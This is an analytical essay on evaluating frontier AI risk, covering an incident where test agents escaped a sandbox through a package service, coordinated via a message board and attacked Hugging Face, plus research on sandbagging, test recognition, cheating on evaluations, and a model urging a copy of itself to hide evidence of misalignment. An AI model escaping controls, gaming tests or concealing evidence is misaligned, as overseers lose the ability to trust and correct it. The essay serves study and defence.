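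They have a strong case. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package service. Until July 20, it did not require all of this work to run in the stronger kind of sandbox that Bhardwaj recommended. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, a security company, told The Stack that the agents did not need a live connection to the package service, because they could have asked a person or a separate program to put packages in a read-only location. OpenAI itself writes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", and recommends several independent layers of control so that a single failure does not let an attacker through.

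OpenAI's report also supports the view that the threat model was out of date. The company already had sandboxes, network restrictions and limited credentials. According to METR, the agents could build their main message board with the minimal permissions they needed to install software. An auditor looking for excessive permissions might therefore have found nothing wrong. OpenAI concludes that companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that limits on human attention and coordination will slow it down. Its agents shared discoveries across separate tests and combined weaknesses that might have looked minor individually. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, who was also on the SANS panel, said this swarming was the only new behaviour in the incident.

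These two readings are compatible. A read-only package store would probably have prevented the message board, whatever OpenAI believed about its agents. But it would have been less convenient, and how much inconvenience a company accepts depends on the attacker it expects. Extra layers of security seem excessive to a company whose worst case is one agent visiting a forbidden website, but they would seem a small inconvenience if it thought hundreds of agents might work together for days.

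Almost any break-in violates some old principle, so it is also easy to say afterwards that the principle would have been enough. But OpenAI can't blame the whole incident on an outdated threat model. By June 27, its staff had seen agents cooperating and misusing the package service, and the company had two weeks to update its assumptions before the attack on Hugging Face began.

### Methods for finding unlisted dangers

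Engineers have methods that are meant to uncover dangers missing from existing lists. One is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes each part of a design, states what it is supposed to do, and applies a fixed set of guidewords to it. The words prompt people to ask about departures from the plan that they might otherwise ignore. For the step in which an agent fetches a package, the questions might look like this:

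| Guideword | Question | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No | What if the agent can't get what it needs? | Agents looked for other ways to get it |
| More | What if agents use the service far more than usual? | The service failed on July 4 |
| Reverse | What if an agent puts something into the service? | Agents left each other messages |
| Other than | What if the service fetches something other than a package? | Agents reached the internet |

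The table makes HAZOP look better than it is, because it is easy to choose the right questions after the event. Suppose a real environment has 50 connections and the team applies seven guidewords to four properties of each, such as volume and timing. The team would have 50 × 7 × 4 = 1,400 questions to discuss, which would take about 117 hours of meetings at five minutes per question. The question that leads to the message board would be one of those 1,400, and the team would still have to see why it mattered.

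HAZOP also needs a clear statement of what each part is for, which a package service has but a general-purpose model lacks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such methods were developed for bounded, predictable systems and may not capture the interactions in frontier AI. HAZOP is therefore more promising for the environment around a model than for the model itself. A related method, the structured what-if technique, uses broader prompts in a guided discussion. It should take less time but relies more on the participants' imagination.

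Another approach is to work backwards from a harm. In a fishbone diagram, the team writes the harm at the head of a drawn fish and adds possible causes as bones. OpenAI could have started with "an agent under test breaks into another company". The agent would need a reason to try, a way out, and enough time to act before anyone stopped it. Looking for a way out would have led the team quite directly to the package service, one of the few things in the sandbox with an outside connection. The team would not have had to predict the agents' interest in the scorer.

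That is an advantage, but the team still has to think of the harm. Ziosi and colleagues also cite a warning that fishbone diagrams are poorly suited to causes that reinforce each other, such as competition between companies. The message board was another example, because it became more useful as more agents joined, which gave others more reason to join. A diagram with separate bones for "agents communicate" and "agents find a way out" might not show how each made the other more likely.

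Open-ended expert testing doesn't require anyone to write down the danger first. Testers get access to a system and time to explore it, and they can follow up anything odd. The incident provides some evidence for this approach, since the agents in effect carried out a huge unplanned test of OpenAI's defences. They found several previously unknown flaws in the package service, even though OpenAI had already tested the sandbox. But OpenAI does not say how much effort went into the earlier tests, so a fair comparison isn't possible, and the agents may have found more because there were so many of them. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly.

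Preparing for outside scrutiny can also turn up incidents that a developer missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material to share with METR, it came across the transcripts containing a fourth, from January. This suggests that a second look is worthwhile, though this one concerned an incident that had already happened. Outside study is also expensive. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study one incident.

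No controlled evidence appears to show that any of these methods finds more unlisted dangers in AI systems than an ordinary checklist. Ziosi and colleagues treat finding events with no precedent as an unsolved problem. A good test would be to give several teams the plans for a system in which something had already gone wrong, without telling them what, and count how many found it. The Hugging Face incident is now too well known for this, so companies would have to use cases they had not yet published.

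Until somebody runs such a test, a company can at least estimate how much its reviewers are missing by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 dangers, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of everything:

- Estimated total: 15 ÷ (10 ÷ 20) = 30 dangers
- Found by at least one team: 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 dangers
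- Probably still missing: 30 − 25 = 5 dangers

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every danger is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a new kind of danger. If both teams trained on the same past incidents, they will overlook the same things, and the estimate will be too low. A company could reduce this error by choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as one of network engineers and one of people who train models.

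No method will produce a complete list of new dangers, so a company also needs a rule for responding to surprises. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Under the company's new rules for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if somebody had classed the alert as severe. The rule therefore depends on a list of the kinds of behaviour that belong in that class, which OpenAI is still working out.

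## Whether test results show what a model can do in use

A developer can test for a listed danger, but the score does not directly show how much harm a release would cause. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test. The developer first has to estimate how good the model is at hacking, since a different test setup might have produced 20% or 60%. It then has to estimate how often the released product would carry out attacks, given its safeguards, tools and users, and how much damage those attacks would do. Each estimate needs different evidence, but people often treat evidence for one as if it settled the others.

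### How much elicitation changes a score

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, including how many tries the model gets and how many tokens it may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much these choices matter. They gave six frontier models five difficult tests, with larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. Each model made ten separate runs at each task. In half of the runs, it learned whether each answer was right. The average gains, in percentage points except where noted, were:

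| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
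| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the test's own scale) | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, because each new attempt uses more tokens. The gains from larger token budgets on the first two tests varied widely between models. Still, an evaluator who had only raised the token budget on HealthBench would have wrongly concluded that extra effort didn't help, even though a few more attempts made a large difference.

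McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if at least one of its answers was right. This scoring is generous for medical questions, because a patient would not know which answer to trust. It is fairer for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked.

The effect of a larger budget is especially clear in hacking tests. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, when each task had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI also tests models on a simulated network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours to break into. No model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

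A low score therefore can't show by itself that an ability is absent. The model may have run out of tokens, lacked a tool that an attacker would have, or just been unlucky. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a certain attack each time it tries:

- An evaluator who runs 5 attempts has a 0.98^5 = 90% chance of seeing no success
- An attacker who runs 200 attempts has a 1 − 0.98^200 = 98% chance of at least one

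The evidence that a model lacks a capability gets stronger if its score stops rising as evaluators add tokens, tools and better instructions. On AISI's simulated network, the progress of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off within the budget, which suggests a real limit. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that a plateau may come from their setup, and that other tools or software might get the model past it. An evaluator can therefore say only that a model failed with a particular setup at a particular cost. This may be enough for a decision if the setup was good and the cost was far more than any likely attacker could afford.

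### Models that hold back, recognise tests or cheat

More tokens will not help much if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably, even with methods that examined the models' internal workings. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task did. This training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score does not prove that a model was. That matters less for a release decision, because the developer mainly needs to know the highest score the model can reach.

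These models held back because people had trained them to, and OpenAI's Astra did so because testers told it to. There is less evidence about whether models hold back unprompted, partly because this would be hard to detect. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

A model may also act differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use in a set of 746 transcripts. Given one random transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best among their own company's models.

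This result shows what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. The examples of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic. But there is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In other experiments, reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

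A model's awareness that it may be in a test weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of ability. A model that writes a working attack during a test can write one, whether or not it suspected a test. But if it leaves a tempting target alone, it may have done so only because it suspected a test.

Cheating can instead make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so AISI suspects that training methods matter as well as ability.

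Asking the models was not a reliable way to detect cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, though it expects detection to get harder as models improve.

Even when evaluators catch the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a person would need. The answer depended on what METR did with the cheating:

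| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Working 11,400 hours would take a person more than five years full time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion was reasonable, but METR's main test contributed little to it.

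### What tests without safeguards leave unknown

Evaluators switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, and AISI can have developers' filters disabled for its own tests. The results do not show how the finished product will behave. Its classifiers, standing instructions and monitoring should make harm less likely than in the test. But a test without safeguards is not always a worst case, because customers may give the product tools, data and long assignments that evaluators never tried.

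OpenAI measured part of this difference after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It tested how often a model working on hacking problems attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task, and compared the simple instructions it gives research models with the instructions and supporting software of a commercial product. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack "can drop over 100x" with the product's setup. It calls the experiments preliminary, and identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another.

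This suggests that the same model can behave very differently depending on what surrounds it. It does not show that the product is safe. OpenAI gives the ratio without the original rate. If half of all agents attacked something under the simple instructions, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.5%, or 50 in every 10,000 agents. In July, agents shared their discoveries, so even a few could have caused a lot of trouble.

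The words "can drop" also do not specify the average effect. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the comparison cannot show which one helped. If it was mostly the instructions, a customer whose agent uses different ones may lose much of the benefit. The test covers only one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI already knew to look for, and the models may have recognised that they were being tested. The break-in happened in a research environment that did not use the production setup, so the figure is weak evidence that OpenAI's internal experiments are safe.

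Evaluators can get closer to real use by giving a new model work that people have asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks. In it, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks like these should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. But OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and the flags count only the misbehaviour that OpenAI detected. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

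### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The harm from a model's dangerous help depends on what people manage to do with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

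The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups took safety training and a short course on using AI but received no other instruction. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

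The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

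This result does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

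Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models probably gave these novices modest help, and a fivefold improvement looks unlikely.

Tests on computers had suggested a much larger effect. Hong and colleagues note that leading models beat experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices solving biology problems at a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

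These results are consistent, because answering a question about growing cells is different from keeping cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. More intensive use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

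Developers should not apply the trial's percentages to models released in late 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and it is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with AI. But a real attack would be harder in some ways, because the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work. A developer assessing a new model should therefore either run another trial or assume that the model helps more than the 2025 ones did, but should not assume that a fourfold gain on a computer means a fourfold gain in the laboratory.

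### Deciding near a threshold

Uncertainty in a score matters most when the score is close to a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. Its new model solves 46 of 100 test tasks. The standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 56%. Without any other evidence, there is roughly a 21% chance that the model's true rate is above 50%.

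The developer should compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose the safeguards cost $2 million, and releasing a model that needs them without them would cause an expected $50 million in harm:

- Expected harm without the safeguards: 0.21 × $50 million = $10.5 million
- Cost of the safeguards: $2 million

The developer should add the safeguards even though the model scored below the 50% threshold. They are worth their cost whenever the chance that the model is actually over the threshold is above 2 ÷ 50 = 4%. That chance corresponds to a measured score of about 41%, so a sensible policy would add safeguards at that score.

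This calculation accounts only for chance in which tasks were included in the test. If the developer used a small token budget, and a larger one would add 12 points, as it did on average for Humanity's Last Exam, the best estimate would be 58% and the chance of being above the threshold about 95%. Running 1,000 tasks with the same small budget would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

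### The case for relying on tests anyway

A developer that gave up on tests would have to judge what its model can do from staff impressions or the model's own account, which are harder to check. A good test can also prove that a model has an ability. When Astra broke out of a hardened browser, OpenAI did not need a precise success rate to know that the model could do it.

Many of the errors also tend to go in a known direction. Putting too little effort into testing usually makes a model look weaker than it is, so a developer can allow a margin for it. Running two models under the same conditions can show whether the new one is stronger. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a comparison at a small budget may hide part of the improvement.

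In response to these findings, AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget above which more computing power does not reveal that a model can solve harder tasks. Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores with a measure of how easily models recognise each test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers briefly train a model on the kind of task in a test before measuring its ability, to remove any deliberate underperformance.

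Evidence about behaviour is harder to improve in this way. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so obviously, because OpenAI would probably notice more serious misbehaviour too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that conventional pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

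## Whether evaluation can keep pace with new capabilities

A test result describes a model at one moment. By the time a developer has noticed a worrying score, agreed on safeguards and built them, it may have a much stronger model. Whether evaluation can keep pace depends on how fast capabilities grow and how long people take to build a test, run it and act on the result.

### How fast measured abilities are growing

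Evaluators often measure progress by models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the best models' time horizons were doubling every eight months in some areas. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute's estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

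Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes one by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) covers software tasks.

| Source of estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | Not stated | 8 months |
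| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 131 days, or about 4.3 months |
| AISI, using METR's results | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The estimates depend partly on the tests. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, about a month longer than the newer set gave. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. But its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out, so the trend does not depend on one unusual release.

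Growth in AI capabilities has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A developer that plans its testing around the old growth rate will therefore tend to test too late.

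None of these figures measures danger directly. AISI's simulated company networks, for instance, have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a model that can do twice as much there may not do twice as much damage to a real bank.

### How long testing takes

Running an existing test is fairly quick. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group first tries a new model on a small set of tasks to find suitable software for it, then gives it six attempts at each task in a larger set. The roughly 1,000 attempts could in theory finish in a day. In practice, the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people check suspicious attempts for cheating. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks, so this step alone would not leave evaluators far behind.

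Evaluators also can't test every new model at once. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and METR published its measurement of an early version on May 8. On that date METR had no such measurement for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns that limited capacity may lead it to skip some models entirely. More money should help, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

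Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model. Both periods are long enough to run METR's existing test but probably too short to build a new one.

Building the tests is the slow part of evaluation. METR introduced its first set of time-horizon tasks in March 2025 and its second on January 29, 2026. It added a warning 99 days later that the second set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. By then, METR's measurements had reached about 17 hours, according to a summary by Globaia.

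Building long tasks is a lot of work because someone has to measure how long people need to do them. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. A new set of 30 tasks, each taking a week of full-time work, with three experts timed on each, would need 30 × 40 × 3 = 3,600 hours of expert work. If models can do tasks twice as long four months later, the next set will need twice as many hours.

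AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The limit makes models easier to compare, but it also affects how fast they appear to improve.

### FrontierMath and other tests that became too easy

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Before OpenAI's o3 model, the best score was 2%. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that they passed this level a year early, scoring 40.7% at the end of 2025. By September 2026, they had reached 94%. Todd (2026) concedes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.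 Almost everyone underestimated it* that the forecast numbers were too low.

Once models score 94%, the test is no longer very useful for measuring progress. A new model that makes half as many mistakes will score only three points higher. Some of the remaining problems may also contain errors, in which case a perfect model could not score 100%.

Tests closer to safety have the same problem as FrontierMath, which does not measure danger. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 benchmarks to study how much models can work out without writing down their reasoning. This ability matters for monitoring because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four.

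A high score can also be misleading if the model has seen the answers. This is called contamination, and it happens when questions and answers from a public test end up in a model's training data. A model that can solve half of a 100-question test would score 70% if it had memorised the answers to 40 of the questions, because it would get those 40 right and half of the other 60. Contamination is the usual reason for keeping test data unpublished. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

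Unpublished test questions largely prevent models from learning the answers in advance, as long as the questions stay secret. But every time an evaluator tests a model on a developer's servers, the questions pass through that developer's systems. When METR tests open-weight models through outside providers, it uses only providers that keep no data. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions. And a model that has never seen the questions could still get them all right, so NIST would have to keep writing harder ones.

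### Setting a threshold with a safety margin

A developer can allow for growth in ability by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. If ability doubles every *d* months and the developer can next assess a model and respond in *t* months, ability grows in the meantime by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months and a gap of six months, the factor is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8.

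A developer might decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out attacks that would take an expert 20 hours. The developer should then set its capability threshold at 20 ÷ 2.8, or about 7 hours. If today's model scores just under 7 hours, its successors should still be below 20 hours when the developer is next ready to act.

The gap has to include the time spent testing and building safeguards as well as the wait between tests. A developer that tests every three months, spends three weeks on the tests and needs two months to build safeguards has a gap of nearly six months.

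The right threshold depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Threshold for a 20-hour danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 11.9 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 8.3 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 7.1 hours |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2.5 hours |

A developer that had relied on AISI's eight-month doubling time would have set the threshold at 11.9 hours. If the true doubling time was four months, successors to a model just below that threshold could have reached about 34 hours by the time the developer responded.

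The score itself is also uncertain. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 40 hours, about 3.5 times as high. A cautious developer would divide by that factor too, which lowers the threshold to 20 ÷ (2.8 × 3.5), or about 2 hours. An error in METR's method had a much smaller effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or a little over a month of growth.

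A threshold of 2 hours would apply to many models. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could already complete cybersecurity tasks of roughly three hours about half the time. The developer would have had to protect both as if they might soon be capable of 20-hour attacks. That may be worthwhile, but it means putting strong safeguards on models that probably do not need them. Better measurements would let the developer use a smaller margin.

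The method fails when capability jumps suddenly, even if the developer does the arithmetic carefully. If a model scores 6 hours and its successor is eight times as capable, the successor scores 48 hours, passing both the threshold and the danger level in one step.

Capabilities can jump even between versions of the same model. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody could have predicted that 30% success rate from earlier scores of zero. The margin also works only for abilities that someone is already measuring. OpenAI's test agents learned to cooperate through a message board before anyone had a score for that ability, so the 2.8-fold margin could not be applied.

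### Deciding when to test again

The simplest rule is to repeat the assessment on a fixed schedule. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has kept to it, but an interval that was suitable becomes too long when progress speeds up. In six months, a measure of capability grows 1.7-fold if it doubles every eight months and 2.8-fold if it doubles every four.

A developer can retest whenever ability has grown by a set amount, say 1.5 times. It would retest after 4.7 months if ability doubles every eight months, and after 2.3 months if it doubles every four. The interval adjusts automatically to the pace of progress, but the developer has to keep measuring that progress with a quick test to know when the full assessment is due. If the quick test averages scores across many skills, a large improvement in one dangerous skill may barely change the result.

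A product update is another natural time to reassess risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes new capability assessments in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, although it covers an update to an existing model family. Regulators could also require new assessments when certified products are updated.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the company's earlier assessment of Fable 5, because the new model was not more capable overall. This saves time and is reasonable when the stronger model has already been tested thoroughly. But overall capability is an average, so Opus 5 could be weaker than Fable 5 at most things and still be better at one that matters.

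AISI has released optstop, a tool that reduces the computing power needed for repeated tests. AISI describes it as software that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Running the test is seldom the slowest step, so optstop probably won't close most of the gap between evaluation and new capabilities.

### Forecasting abilities before training ends

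Developers would have more time to prepare if they knew what a model could do before they finished training it. They can extend the trend from smaller or earlier models, then build harder tests and stronger safeguards while the new model trains. Even a fairly rough forecast can help developers see that their current tests will soon be useless.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have had mixed results. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was nearly exact on FrontierMath, at 40% against a result of 40.7%, but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

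Most of these errors are underestimates of progress, the more dangerous kind, because a developer that expects slow progress will prepare too late. The developer can correct for this by planning for the fast end of the forecast range. But forecasters have usually predicted scores on known benchmarks, and a developer needs to know when a model will acquire an ability that may not have a benchmark yet.

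Tests that are too easy also make forecasts hard to check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a forecast that the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. A month later, its author thought this was too low. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of 24 hours depending on how METR treated cheating, so the test could not settle whether the forecast was too high or too low.

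### Tests without a fixed ceiling

AI systems will take longer to saturate a benchmark of unsolved problems than one with known answers. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* discusses FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of meaningful research questions that mathematicians have not solved. Since the problems are unsolved, their solutions cannot have leaked into the training data. A solution is also direct evidence that the model can do research-level work in that area.

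Asking a model to find unknown flaws in real software, as Astra did during one of OpenAI's tests, is the cybersecurity equivalent of giving it an unsolved mathematics problem. This is much closer to what worries people than a set of exercises. However, the evaluator doesn't know how many flaws there are, so it can't tell whether a model that finds none is weak or the software is sound. Unsolved mathematics problems have the same drawback. People also need time to check new results, and testing on real systems can cause damage.

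AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a useful score. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI is now building harder networks and adding active defenders. If the defenders are AI systems, they could improve along with the attackers, and the test might stay difficult for longer. But the score would then depend on the defenders' strength as well as the attacker's. A model that wins half the time against stronger defenders may be much more dangerous than last year's model that won half the time against weaker ones, so AISI would need to keep some of the old defenders for comparison.

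### Handing tests and judgement to AI

AI could speed up the slowest parts of evaluation. It can write tasks, run them overnight and read thousands of records of what an agent did. METR already uses language models to flag possible cheating, though people check the flagged attempts before METR finalises a score. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and compare their interpretation with the record.

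This works best when the answer can be checked without relying on the AI's opinion. A computer can check whether an attack opened a locked file, but it can't as easily check whether a new test measures the right danger or which of two safety projects would be more useful.

A developer could check a model's judgement by giving it pairs of safety proposals and comparing its choices with those of experts. This would take many pairs. If the model agreed with the experts on 60 pairs out of 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, so the model might be only slightly better than guessing. The experts' choices are also opinions, so some of the disagreements may be their mistakes rather than the model's.

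A developer that wanted to let a model choose its safety tests would need direct evidence that the model chooses well. High scores in coding or mathematics would not be enough, because a computer can check much of that work.

Using models to evaluate other models also creates a conflict of interest. METR reports that in some incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. An AI evaluator might go along with such a request, particularly if it is a copy of the model under test. Using an evaluator from another developer should reduce this risk, and people can check a random sample of the results. The sample would have to be large enough to catch rare problems, so checking it would use up some of the time that automation saved.

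### Assessing a whole company

An outside group can also assess everything a company is running at a given time, instead of waiting for each release. METR did this for its "Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)". According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

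A test of one public model could not have supported that conclusion. The risk depends on which internal models a company has, what access its agents have and how closely people watch them, so it can change even if the company releases nothing.

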